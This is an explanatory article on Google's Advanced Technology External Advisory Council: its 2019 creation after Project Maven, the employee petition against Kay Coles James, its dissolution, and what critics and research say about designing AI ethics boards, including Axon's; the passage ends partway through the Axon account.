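# Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) and its 2019 collapse

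## What Google set up and who was on it

The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) was a panel of eight outside experts that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to advise it on hard questions about artificial intelligence. One member withdrew within days, and nearly 2,500 Google employees petitioned the company to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Google ended the council on 4 April, before the members had met, as The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) noted.

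### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The council grew out of a dispute over Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, which according to VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) included TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for building machine learning systems. Google reportedly also planned a surveillance tool that would let military analysts click on a building, vehicle, person or crowd and see everything associated with it.

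In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). VentureBeat put the number of signatures above 4,000. Google decided not to renew the contract. Days after confirming this, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, it published the AI Principles, its rules for developing and using AI. Google revised the principles in February 2025.

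The principles that Google published in June 2018 begin with seven objectives. AI applications should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy by design, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six. Then come four areas that Google undertook to stay out of:

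- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that breaks norms accepted between countries;
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with broadly recognised principles of human rights and international law.

Google also said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

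Google called these "concrete standards", but most of them require further judgement to settle a case. For example, where a technology carries a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Kelleher also pointed out that it was unclear which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", and that Google did not identify the norms that surveillance must respect.

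Google had its own staff interpret the principles. Six months after publishing them, it described an internal review made up of three groups. A responsible innovation team handled daily operations and first assessments. It included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers, and policy and privacy advisers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed technical knowledge. A council of senior executives took the most difficult cases, including decisions that affected several products.

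By then the reviewers had completed more than 100 reviews, in which they weighed the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes of a product or deal. Google wrote that most cases fitted the principles. Some projects changed after review. For research on visual speech recognition, which works out what people are saying from video of their faces, Google spelled out the benefits for people who need assistance and the limits of the model, to reduce the potential for misuse. In a small number of cases, such as general-purpose face recognition, Google held a product back. It didn't say how many cases fell into each group, so the update is poor evidence of how often a review altered what Google did.

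The final decisions seem to have been made inside Google. In its *AI Principles review process*, an undated and probably later outline, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application and executives decide when several products are at stake, with nobody from outside the company taking part. Either decision can become a precedent for later cases.

In its December 2018 update, Google also promised to create an external advisory group of experts from various disciplines to complement the internal review. This group became ATEAC, which Google announced in March 2019. VentureBeat interpreted the announcement as an attempt to fend off criticism of private AI work, and noted that it came a day after Amazon pledged $10 million for research on AI fairness. ATEAC is unlikely to have been a hasty response to Amazon, because Google had promised an outside group at least three months earlier. But Google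 may well have had its reputation in mind from the start, since it drew up the principles under pressure from its staff.

### The published terms

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced ATEAC at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference in San Francisco. Walker's blog post *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), published the same day, set out the terms. The council would consider some of the "most complex challenges" arising under the AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, and provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". It would serve for 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Members would represent their own views, not those of their institutions.

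On stage, Walker left the council's programme open, saying he wanted to sit down with the council "and see what agenda they want to set" (The Japan Times, 2019). He also wanted the members to "question our assumptions", according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*.

Google planned to publish a report summarising the council's discussions, and The Japan Times and VentureBeat both expected it by the end of the year. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) said instead that the council would write reports with feedback on Google's projects. Walker's post contains only the plan for a summary published by Google. Under that plan, Google would have controlled the only official public record of its advisers' feedback, although it also encouraged members to share general lessons in their other work.

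Under the published terms, the council had no power to approve, stop or change a decision, and Google had no duty to respond to its advice or explain why it rejected any. Google also did not explain how it had chosen the eight members, which internal documents they could see, or who would chair the meetings. The council's lack of power soon became a main criticism of it. Joanna Bryson, one of the members, later wrote that Google had never intended the council to have executive control.

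The announcement also does not mention pay. Members were probably unpaid, but the evidence is thin. The journalist Kelsey Piper called membership an unpaid position in Vox on 3 April 2019, in a passage that Currier (2019) reproduced. Futurism also reported that the council was unpaid, but it drew on Vox's coverage and may not be an independent source.

There was some confusion about what kind of body this was. Google called it an advisory council on advanced technology. Bryson's employer, the University of Bath, added "ethics" to the name in *Joanna Bryson joins new Google AI ethics advisory council*, and much of the press called it an ethics board. Bryson later objected to that label, although DIGIT had earlier quoted her complaining about the absence of transparency "over an ethics board". The label mattered because people expect members of an ethics board to have some moral authority,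 or at least training in ethics, while a panel meant to tell a company things it does not know has good reason to include a diplomat or a drone maker.

### The eight members

The table gives each member's post in March 2019 and the expertise for which Google presented them.

| Member | Post | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor of information technology and public policy, Carnegie Mellon University | Behavioural economics, privacy |
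| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa; assistant professor, Stellenbosch University | Applied and computational mathematics, data science |
| De Kai | Professor of computer science and engineering, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Natural language processing, music technology, machine learning |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, a company working on automation and data in energy and defence | Industrial engineering, drones |
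| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor of computer science, University of Bath | Psychology, AI, AI ethics |
| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation | Public policy; government service at local, state and federal level |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor of philosophy and ethics of information, University of Oxford | Digital ethics |
| William J. Burns | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former US deputy secretary of state | Diplomacy, foreign policy |

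Five of the eight were academics, two ran think tanks and one ran a company. Four worked mainly in the United States, two in Britain, one in South Africa and one in Hong Kong. Several had advised public bodies. Bryson had helped write principles of robotics for the British research councils in 2010, and Floridi chaired the data ethics group of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. Gibbens had managed engineering and logistics for Air Force One and for the Global Hawk, a military surveillance drone. People who remembered Project Maven objected to her defence work, but James drew more anger for her positions on transgender rights, immigration and climate.

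In the longer biographies linked from its blog post, Google (2019) called James's organisation, the Heritage Foundation, "a conservative think tank" that promotes conservative policies based on five principles: free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom, traditional American values and a strong national defence. The blog post itself listed the other four principles but left out "traditional American values" and the word "conservative".

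Google may have just been trimming, since it shortened all eight biographies for the post. But the cuts removed the only words that told a reader where Heritage stands on social questions, which were the focus of the objections to James. They also hid a likely reason for choosing her. Google could have written that it wanted a prominent conservative on the council, and defended that. Instead it referred only generally to diverse perspectives and described James in a way that made her politics hard to make out. Neither document contains an explanation for the difference.

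### How Google chose the members, and what they were to do first

The fullest account of the selection comes from Bryson, in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, a blog post that she wrote shortly after the council ended. Google, she reported, had told her that it looked for four things:

- knowledge that Google did not have in-house;
- diversity across broad spectrums, with no member standing for a particular group;
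- a strong likelihood that the person would be forceful, articulate and critical, whatever the consequences;
- the ability to sit at a table and listen, to change position on learning something new, and to treat the others with respect.

The last two criteria can conflict, since someone who seems to fit one may seem a poor fit for the other. After the argument broke out on social media, Bryson spoke to every member she did not already know, or to someone who worked in that member's field, and concluded that Google had assembled "exactly the advisory council they wanted". She was hardly a neutral judge, having defended her decision to stay on, and the public learned of the criteria second-hand, through her. Still, they fit the list of members better than the theory that Google was recruiting ethicists.

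The members did not choose each other, and they learned late who the others were. Bryson described an email that "finally revealed" the names, which suggests that the members had already agreed to serve. She did not say when it arrived, and admitted that she was busy and put off looking the others up. The eight members had very different politics, and Google had evidently not given Bryson a clear account of why each of the others was there. She told the Telegraph, in remarks that DIGIT reported, that she "couldn't imagine that they didn't have a good reason" for some of the appointments.

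Google had also decided the main business of the first meeting, although Walker had suggested on stage that the council would set the agenda. The members were to spend a full day "stress testing" a draft policy on face recognition that Google's staff had written. Bryson estimated that this day was at least a quarter of all the time Google expected from them.

Face recognition was a current issue for Google's business. In December 2018 the company had announced that its cloud division would not offer general-purpose face recognition APIs "before working through important technology and policy questions" (Engadget, *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology*, 2018). An API, or application programming interface, lets other organisations' software use a service. Customers could use a general-purpose face recognition API for almost anything, from finding missing persons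 to following people through a city.

In its statement, Google committed to a delay of unknown length. Walker did not specify which questions needed answers, or whether Google would refuse to sell to police forces and the military once it had them, according to IAPP's *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech*, a summary by an association of privacy professionals. A finished policy could have settled both points. Google's competitor Amazon had already provided its Rekognition system to law enforcement in Florida and Washington state, VentureBeat reported. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, the system wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon disputed the test's accuracy.

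So the council's first task would have been to examine the reasoning behind a decision Google had not yet made, on a product it could have sold. Outside advice is useful at that stage because the company can still act on it. The draft's scope is unclear. When Bryson talked to people at Google after the council had ended, she wanted to ask whether the policy covered only faces or also other signals software can use to learn about a person, such as posture, the sound of speech and laughter, and the way someone moves a pen on a tablet. But her time was short, and she used it for questions that would help her judge whether the end of the council was a real loss. She presumed that Google still had its policy and that it remained untested.

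## The petition, the resignation and the dissolution

Critics began objecting to the council within days of its announcement on 26 March 2019. Most objected to James, first on social media and Google's internal message boards, then in a petition.

### The first objections and Acquisti's withdrawal

Employees on the message boards called James "intolerant" and the Heritage Foundation "amazingly wrong" about climate change, immigration and especially LGBTQ equality, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*. Some described the appointment as "horribly negligent or outright malicious". They worried about the council's influence on Google's technology and about what the appointment meant for their transgender colleagues. One employee wrote that people like James think some Google staff "either do not or should not exist".

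Other employees defended the appointment. Some wanted a wider range of views in the discussion about AI. Others thought the council was probably "a political creation" and so needed a conservative on it. Their opponents dismissed this as pandering. The Verge relied on unnamed sources for these messages, but a petition drafter confirmed one message to MIT Technology Review. The messages are therefore probably genuine, though they don't show how many employees were on each side.

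On Saturday 30 March, Alessandro Acquisti, the privacy researcher from Carnegie Mellon, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. He wrote that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to do that work. He declined to say more when Fortune asked him (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*).

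Many people connected Acquisti's withdrawal with James. The timing and his mention of inclusion make that plausible, but he did not name her, and his words would fit an objection to Google or to the council's lack of power just as well.

### The petition's argument

On Monday 1 April, a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate published an open letter on Medium asking Google to remove James from the council. Gizmodo Australia reprinted the full text.

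The organisers started with James's record, calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and pointing to several of her tweets. The Washington Examiner reproduced two of these, both from the week before Google announced the council. On 20 March James wrote that "powerful nations are pressing for the radical redefining of sex", and that changing the definition of women to include men could erase efforts to empower women. The next day she wrote that the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, would shut down businesses and charities and "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males".

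These were also Heritage's positions. The foundation argued that the bill would penalise people for their beliefs about marriage and biological sex. It cited a Colorado baker sued by a customer for refusing to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple, and Catholic hospitals sued for refusing to perform hysterectomies on patients changing their gender. Jerry Nadler, the Democratic chair of the House Judiciary Committee, replied that no federal law explicitly stopped people from losing their jobs, homes or medical care for being gay or transgender.

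The petitioners had good evidence that James opposed legal protections that many of their colleagues wanted. One drafter told MIT Technology Review that James "denies trans people exist", which is more than the two tweets show. On immigration, the magazine cited Heritage's hard line rather than anything James had written herself.

The organisers then argued that AI's potential harms "follow historical patterns of discrimination and exclusion", and gave two kinds of examples. Some systems don't recognise trans people, "hear" more feminine voices or "see" women of colour. Others may work as intended but be used in harmful ways, such as for police surveillance, profiling immigrants or automating weapons. The petitioners thought that in both cases the people most at risk were those whose protection James opposed. This part of the letter bears most directly on the council's work, because Google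 planned to have the members spend their first meeting on a face recognition policy, and some algorithms had misidentified transgender people.

The petition then claimed that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views" and implies that hers is "a valid perspective worthy of inclusion in its decision making". On this view, the appointment was wrong whatever advice James went on to give. This is the most disputable step in the argument, since a company can consult people without agreeing with them, and Walker had written that members would represent their individual perspectives. But he had also written that Google was "honored" to announce them, and a seat on the council gave its holder some standing, even without any power over Google's decisions.

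Finally, the organisers wanted Google to put representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making". Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had already been asking the company to involve marginalised people in its discussions of AI. She thought Google had done the opposite.

The letter contains no request to end the council and no mention of Dyan Gibbens, the drone company executive, or of the limits on what the council could do.

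### Who signed

The number of signatures grew quickly:

- By late morning on 1 April, more than 500 employees had signed, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week*, and by 5:30 pm Eastern time MIT Technology Review put the total at 855 employees and 143 other people.
- By the end of 2 April, the organisers told The Verge, more than 1,600 employees had signed.
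- The highest exact figure is 2,476 employees, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019).

James and Senator Ted Cruz later cited more than 2,500 signatures, slightly above the earlier figure. Employees signed anonymously, so outsiders had to trust the organisers' count. Still, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, cited 2,500 in his Senate testimony in July.

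Bhatia told the senators that this was "something around 2%" of Google's employees, which was roughly right. Alphabet reported 103,459 employees at the end of March 2019, and 2,476 is about 2.4% of that. The share of Google's own staff would be a little higher, because Alphabet also owns other companies. But the percentage is a poor guide to how seriously Google took the petition. It counts only the people who signed within a few days, so it doesn't measure how many others agreed or disagreed. Google had also given way to a minority before. It retreated from Project Maven after about 4,000 signatures, and it changed its policies on sexual harassment after a walkout in late 2018 that Kowitt put at 20,000 employees.

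The first list of outside supporters had 38 names, including Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League; Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor of information studies at UCLA; Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who directed the AI Now Institute at New York University; and the writers Naomi Klein and Rebecca Solnit. By 4 April the organisers counted over 300 supporters from industry, academia and civil society.

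### "Diversity of thought" and James's reply

Google did not answer requests for comment from The Verge or Fortune, and its main defence of the appointment became public through the petition. The organisers wrote that "the person who took credit for appointing James", whom they did not name, had defended the choice by saying she was there to ensure "diversity of thought". They called this a "weaponization of the language of diversity", presumably because companies had adopted that language to include groups that others had shut out, and Google was using it to justify including someone who opposed protections for such groups.

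One of Joanna Bryson's tweets suggests a more political reason. The Bath computer scientist wrote that she had questioned Google about some of its associations before, and that "they say they need diversity in order to be convincing to society broadly". Her example was the Republican Party. James could have served that aim, which required a conservative whom Republicans trusted, as well as the separate aim of getting better advice, which required one who would tell Google something new.

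Google had reasons to court Republicans. In December 2018, Republicans on a House committee spent much of a nearly four-hour hearing pressing Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, about alleged bias against conservatives. Around the time of the ATEAC announcement, Pichai met President Trump, who tweeted that they had discussed "political fairness". MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have created the council, and included James and Gibbens, to appease its right-wing critics. The evidence is circumstantial and does not rule out that Google also wanted James's views.

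After the council ended, James replied in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), a Washington Post article that Heritage republished. She wrote that she had agreed to join to contribute a conservative perspective and to test her thinking against people who might disagree. She also had an interest in Google's conduct because Heritage relied on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience, and worried about reports that the company suppressed conservative voices. Bloomberg wrote that there was no proof for such claims. James had taken the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly.

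She wrote that the employees responded with "name-calling and character assassination" and called her anti-immigrant, anti-LGBTQ and a bigot. She found the last label "odd", as a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. In 1961, aged 12, she was one of about two dozen black children who integrated an all-white junior high school in Richmond, Virginia. White pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. The Google employees' hostility reminded her of that time.

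The word "bigot" does not appear in the petition, though James may have had other messages in mind. She had experienced discrimination herself, but that does not answer the petitioners' main complaint, about her positions on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Her article did not mention the tweets, the Equality Act or the argument about who suffers when AI fails.

James made a better point about procedure when she wrote that the other members had lost the chance to question her about what they might see as a contradiction between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". The petitioners had asked for her removal before she had attended any meetings. They would probably reply that her views were already public, and that the people affected by those views shouldn't have to wait for her to explain them. How convincing this is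 depends on whether one sees a seat on the council mainly as an honour or as a chance to argue.

### Gibbens and the other members

The separate objection to Gibbens concerned her drone company and her earlier work on military drones. Her appointment reopened the argument among Google's staff over military work. Bloomberg reported that some AI experts and activists had asked Google to remove her. Piper's Vox article of 3 April, which Currier excerpted, reported petitions against both Gibbens and James. It said thousands of employees had signed the petition against James but gave no number for the one against Gibbens.

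Vox, quoted by Common Dreams, reported that people had "swamped" the remaining members with demands to justify staying. Two of them responded at some length and took quite different positions.

Bryson defended staying. Asked about James, she tweeted, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people", without saying whom she meant. This was her best-known remark, but it was a poor defence of the council. She gave more considered reasons in a blog post after the council ended. She believed that privacy would need deliberate and coordinated defence from then on, and that the internal policies of companies like Google were part of it. Governments had to make and enforce the law, she argued, but companies could not "just sit and wait" for it. The people she had talked to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do, and she thought the council could help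 them. She also linked to another of her posts, titled *Bullying and shunning are problems, not solutions*.

These reasons concern the good a member could do from inside the council. They don't depend on agreeing with James, and Bryson did not defend her views. A petitioner could accept all of these reasons and still object that Google should have found a different conservative.

Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher, stayed on the council but sided with the petitioners about James. The Register (2019) reported that he had not known in advance who the other members would be. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted a statement in which he called asking for her advice "a grave error" that sent the wrong message about the whole project. Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views in a broader context", he wrote. He hoped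 that James would resign and had personally recommended that Google remove her. If neither happened, he asked, "what is the right moral stance to take"?

Floridi left that question open, which is easy to read as a warning that he might resign. He had not resigned when Google ended the council. Bubacarr Bah, William Burns, De Kai and Gibbens apparently made no public statements during the dispute.

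### Why Google ended the council

On the afternoon of Thursday 4 April, a Google spokesperson told Vox that the company was ending ATEAC. Google added the same statement to the top of Walker's original post. The company wrote that it had become clear the council could not function as it had wanted "in the current environment". Google was "going back to the drawing board" and would find different ways of getting outside opinions. It did not explain what it meant by "current environment", and did not mention James or the petition.

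James wrote that Google had "given in to the mentality of a rage mob", and asked how it could now expect conservatives to defend it against hostile policies from the left. The petition's organisers also attributed the council's end to pressure from the campaign, tweeting "ATEAC is over, and we did this together" on the day Google dissolved it.

Google gave its fullest account three months later, on 16 July, when Bhatia testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on the Constitution. Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the hearing. The committee's *Google and Censorship through Search Engines* (2019) lists its witnesses and documents. The most detailed report of the exchange is del Guidice's *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel* (2019), published on The Daily Signal, then Heritage's news site. Cruz's written questions after the hearing confirm the main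 point.

Cruz said Google had acted on the employees' recommendation by dissolving the council. Bhatia replied, "No, Senator, we did not", and said that "a number of members of the committee other than Ms. James" had decided to withdraw. When Cruz pressed him, Bhatia added that continuing would not be viable, given what Google was seeing with the other members.

The public record shows that only one member, Acquisti, withdrew, not "a number of members", and a council of seven could still have met. Acquisti left two days before the petition appeared, so the petition cannot have caused him to leave, although the earlier criticism of James might have.

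In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*, Cruz asked whether Bhatia had meant Acquisti and Floridi, and whether Google had considered replacing James or the members who did not want to serve with her. In its written answer, Google referred to "resignations or threats of resignations by individuals" but named nobody and did not answer the question about replacements.

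This claim is weaker than the one Bhatia made at the hearing, and more believable. Members may well have told Google privately that they would leave, and Floridi came close to saying so in his public statement. Even if they did, the protest would still be relevant, because Floridi, like the petitioners, objected to James, and members were facing public demands to explain why they stayed. The threats of resignation were probably one way the dispute over James ended the council, rather than a separate cause.

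In the same questions, Cruz accused Google of giving James's opponents a "heckler's veto", which he defined as censorship out of concern that a speaker's opponents will react in hostile, disruptive or even violent ways. The term fits only loosely, because the employees who signed the letter were trying to persuade Google, which was free to refuse. The pressure on individual council members to defend themselves is closer to Cruz's definition.

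Bhatia was right in the narrow sense that Google did not do what the petitioners had asked. They wanted it to remove James and, judging by their letter, keep the council. Removing her would also have met Floridi's objection, but The Verge had pointed out two days before Google dissolved the council that backing down could anger conservatives who already distrusted the company. Keeping her risked further resignations and a longer fight with staff. Dissolving the council let Google avoid choosing between the two, though it still angered James and Cruz.

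## Was the council's design at fault?

The dispute over James ended ATEAC, but several critics thought the council would have been weak whoever sat on it. Soon after Google dissolved it, MIT Technology Review asked experts in AI, technology and ethics what had gone wrong, and published their answers as *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Some of the faults they named would have limited what the council could achieve, and others help explain why it collapsed within days.

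### No authority to stop a project

Sam Gregory, program director of the human rights group Witness, wrote that a council like ATEAC needs "authority to say no to projects". He also wanted Google to judge projects by an explicit framework, preferably international human rights law, and to exclude anyone with a record of discrimination or abuse.

Academics, campaigners and senior technology staff had told Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, that Google could interpret its AI Principles without giving up any long-term growth strategy, partly because it had not properly defined how it would enforce them. Selinger thought an outside board could make executives more accountable, but only if it had "clear and robust institutional powers" and answered publicly for its own work. Otherwise, it might become part of an "ethics-washing machine".

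Ethics washing means using ethics bodies or statements to look responsible without accepting limits on what a company does. ATEAC's published terms fit that description fairly well, since Google gained eight respected names and took on no duty to follow their advice or even answer it. The planned first meeting fits it less well, because a company that only wanted the names had little reason to give outspoken people a full day with an unpublished draft policy on face recognition. Google's response to their objections would have been the best evidence of whether the council was ethics washing, but Google ended it before they could make any.

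Advice can also change decisions without a veto. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note that a board can publish its decisions, its members can resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can put pressure on management. They still think boards with legally binding powers are likely to be more effective, but they expect many companies to refuse to create one, and the law may limit how much power a company can give a board. The only board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, a much narrower authority than Gregory wanted.

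### Secrecy and the meeting schedule

Rashida Richardson, director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, wanted companies to disclose how they choose the members of ethics boards and exactly what the boards are for. Without this, she wrote, nobody can tell whether a board is a moral compass or "just another rubber stamp". Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, similarly complained that Google had announced the council without its selection criteria and had said very little about why it created the council or what impact it hoped to have. She thought the discussion might have gone differently if Google had given more context.

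Google did have criteria, as Bryson later reported, so it could easily have published them. Doing so would probably have cleared up the confusion over whether ATEAC was an ethics board. It is much less likely to have saved James's appointment, because the petitioners had already rejected the "diversity of thought" explanation.

Google's secrecy towards the members probably did more damage. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, called it "a huge mistake" not to tell all the members who they would be working with. If Floridi had known about James before joining, he could have declined or objected in private instead of criticising the choice in public. Pao also held the members partly responsible because she thought they should look into any group before committing to it.

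Raicu also argued that four meetings a year were unlikely to change the direction of research or products when engineers build and revise software in short cycles. "We need agile ethics input, too," she wrote. Her argument is convincing for individual products but less so for policies. A face recognition policy could apply to many products over several years, so one well-prepared day on it could be worth a lot.

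According to Schuett and colleagues, the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had only two official meetings a year and still changed several of the company's decisions. But its members were also in contact between meetings when needed. Google announced no such arrangement for ATEAC, nor any way for the council to call its own meetings. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that can't call its own meetings cannot respond properly to emergencies.

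### Who had a seat

Patrick Lin, who directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, thought Google had appointed too few "actual ethicists", meaning people with professional training in theoretical and applied ethics. He counted one philosopher among the council's eight members. He argued that people would have been alarmed if Google had set up a council on AI law with only one lawyer. Lin welcomed other experts but wanted ethicists at the core.

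Bryson rejected the premise, writing that ATEAC was a technology advisory council and that not every member needed to know about ethics, any more than about machine learning, law or philosophy. Google already had ethicists on its internal review. Still, Lin had a point, because many hard cases under the AI Principles depend on ethical questions, such as how much benefit justifies a risk of harm. Floridi would have had to handle much of that discussion, perhaps with Bryson's help.

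Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, an outside supporter of the petition, was more concerned about people with no professional standing. She wanted Google to hear from "experts on their own lived experiences", particularly those most at risk from AI. Jake Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, likewise expected politically marginal groups to suffer the worst harms from automated decisions.

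Bryson replied that the members were meant to have lived experiences as different from each other's as possible. James, for example, had experienced discrimination herself. But a varied group of professors and executives may still include nobody who has been misidentified by a face recognition system or tracked by police using one. There is a practical reason to consult such people, since Schuett and colleagues argue that diverse perspectives make a board more likely to notice risks that nobody has seen before.

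Buolamwini suggested that Google pay communities to review products and services during development, with transparency and continuous oversight. She also wanted Google and other members of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, to put part of their profits into research on ethics and accountability. Paid reviews seem better than one or two reserved seats, whose holders would have had to speak for very large groups at four meetings a year.

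### Bryson's defence and the case against any council

Bryson thought the critics had judged ATEAC by the wrong standard. Google wanted advice rather than supervision. It sought people who thought differently from its own staff, "people Google would never have in house", and wanted them to disagree. She expected "excellent, well-informed stress testing" of the face recognition policy, and perhaps even a consensus that Google could act on. She later added a link to *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, a new paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

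She also asked her contacts at Google who they thought she was and what she could have done, and came to believe that the council's end was a real loss. She wrote that everyone would be "less safe next month" than if the council had met, especially the disadvantaged communities on whose behalf people had attacked it.

That last claim is hard to defend. Google could have ignored the council's advice, and it had already declined to sell general-purpose face recognition, so the loss of one meeting is unlikely to have put many people at risk within a month. The more modest claim that Google lost a chance to hear strong objections to its draft is convincing. If Google wanted disagreement, it prepared badly, since it announced no procedure for when one member objected to another.

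Adam Greenfield, author of *Radical Technologies*, thought it might be for the best that the "fig leaf" of ethical development was gone, because he could not imagine any such panel's advice standing in the way of the market or of competition between developers. He disliked AI in general and compared his feelings to the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

Others thought organised employees were a better check. Os Keyes, a PhD student at the University of Washington, had no advice for Google, which Keyes thought was doing what corporations exist to do. Keyes wrote that "direct organizing works", told Google staff to ask outsiders what they needed, and told people outside the company to press their representatives about regulation and lobbying.

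Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an assistant professor at the same university, pointed to staff protests over Project Maven, sexual harassment policies and Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google had planned for China. She wanted Google to empower marginalised employees who were ready to organise, but also called for regulation and outside oversight. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University preferred open antagonism to friendly partnerships. She wrote that ethics boards are "nobody's day job" and at worst give a company cover.

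By April 2019, Google's employees had changed more of its decisions than ATEAC had. But employees can only protest against what they know about, and while a mass petition can get a contract or a council cancelled, it's poorly suited to finding the weak clause in a draft policy. Companies don't have to choose between employee pressure and an advisory board, since the board's objections carry more weight if employees might act on them.

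### ATEAC and the research on board design

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices. They define an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, which includes ATEAC, although Bryson objected to the label. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) defines an AI ethics committee more narrowly, as a body that develops standard processes for decisions and approves and monitors projects. Google's internal review came much closer to this narrower definition than ATEAC did.

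| Choice | Main options | ATEAC |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review risk management, interpret principles, receive whistleblowers' reports | Advice on hard questions under the AI Principles |
| Legal form | A separate entity under contract, or part of the company | Outside individuals; no separate entity announced |
| Membership | How members join and leave, their number, expertise, time and pay | Eight people chosen by Google for 2019, probably unpaid; no published rule for removing or replacing them |
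| Decision rules | Voting, meetings, publication, binding force | Four meetings and a summary published by Google; no published voting rule; nothing binding |
| Resources | Funding, information, outside expertise | None announced |

The council's responsibilities were broad for so few meetings. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* mentions topics including military work, the use of AI by authoritarian states, and the unequal effects of algorithms on different groups.

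ATEAC was easy to end because its legal form gave it none of the protection an outside body can have, even though its members came from outside Google. Meta, by contrast, set up a trust to fund its Oversight Board and paid for several years in advance, which makes it harder for the company to use money to influence the board's decisions. Google had made no similar commitments to ATEAC that it would have had to unwind.

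Membership explains more of the collapse. Schuett and colleagues cite ATEAC as an example of how poor first appointments can threaten a whole board, and suggest that companies will often do better to let a special formation committee choose the members. They would allow a board to remove a member only with a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of its code of conduct. Under such rules, Google could at least have told the petitioners who would decide about James and on what grounds. The rules might not have satisfied anyone, since James had posted the tweets before Google announced the council, and a code of conduct might not have covered them.

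The framework's advice on choosing James is mixed. Schuett and colleagues favour diverse members but warn that highly controversial ones can put off other candidates and damage a board's credibility. They base their recommendations mostly on reasoning and a handful of cases, and admit that the right design depends heavily on context.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon's board had much of what ATEAC lacked. Members received $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each board meeting they attended, and travel expenses. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, gave them staff support, did research and drafted their reports, two of which the board published. Axon had also committed to consulting them. But they had no veto. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members who resigned wrote that they had all joined "understanding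 that we are advisory only".

For a time this worked. The members said their advice had kept face recognition out of Axon's products and had led to the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. They also persuaded the company to set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. This is good evidence against Greenfield's view that no advisory panel can get in the way of business.

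The board then spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use a drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need.

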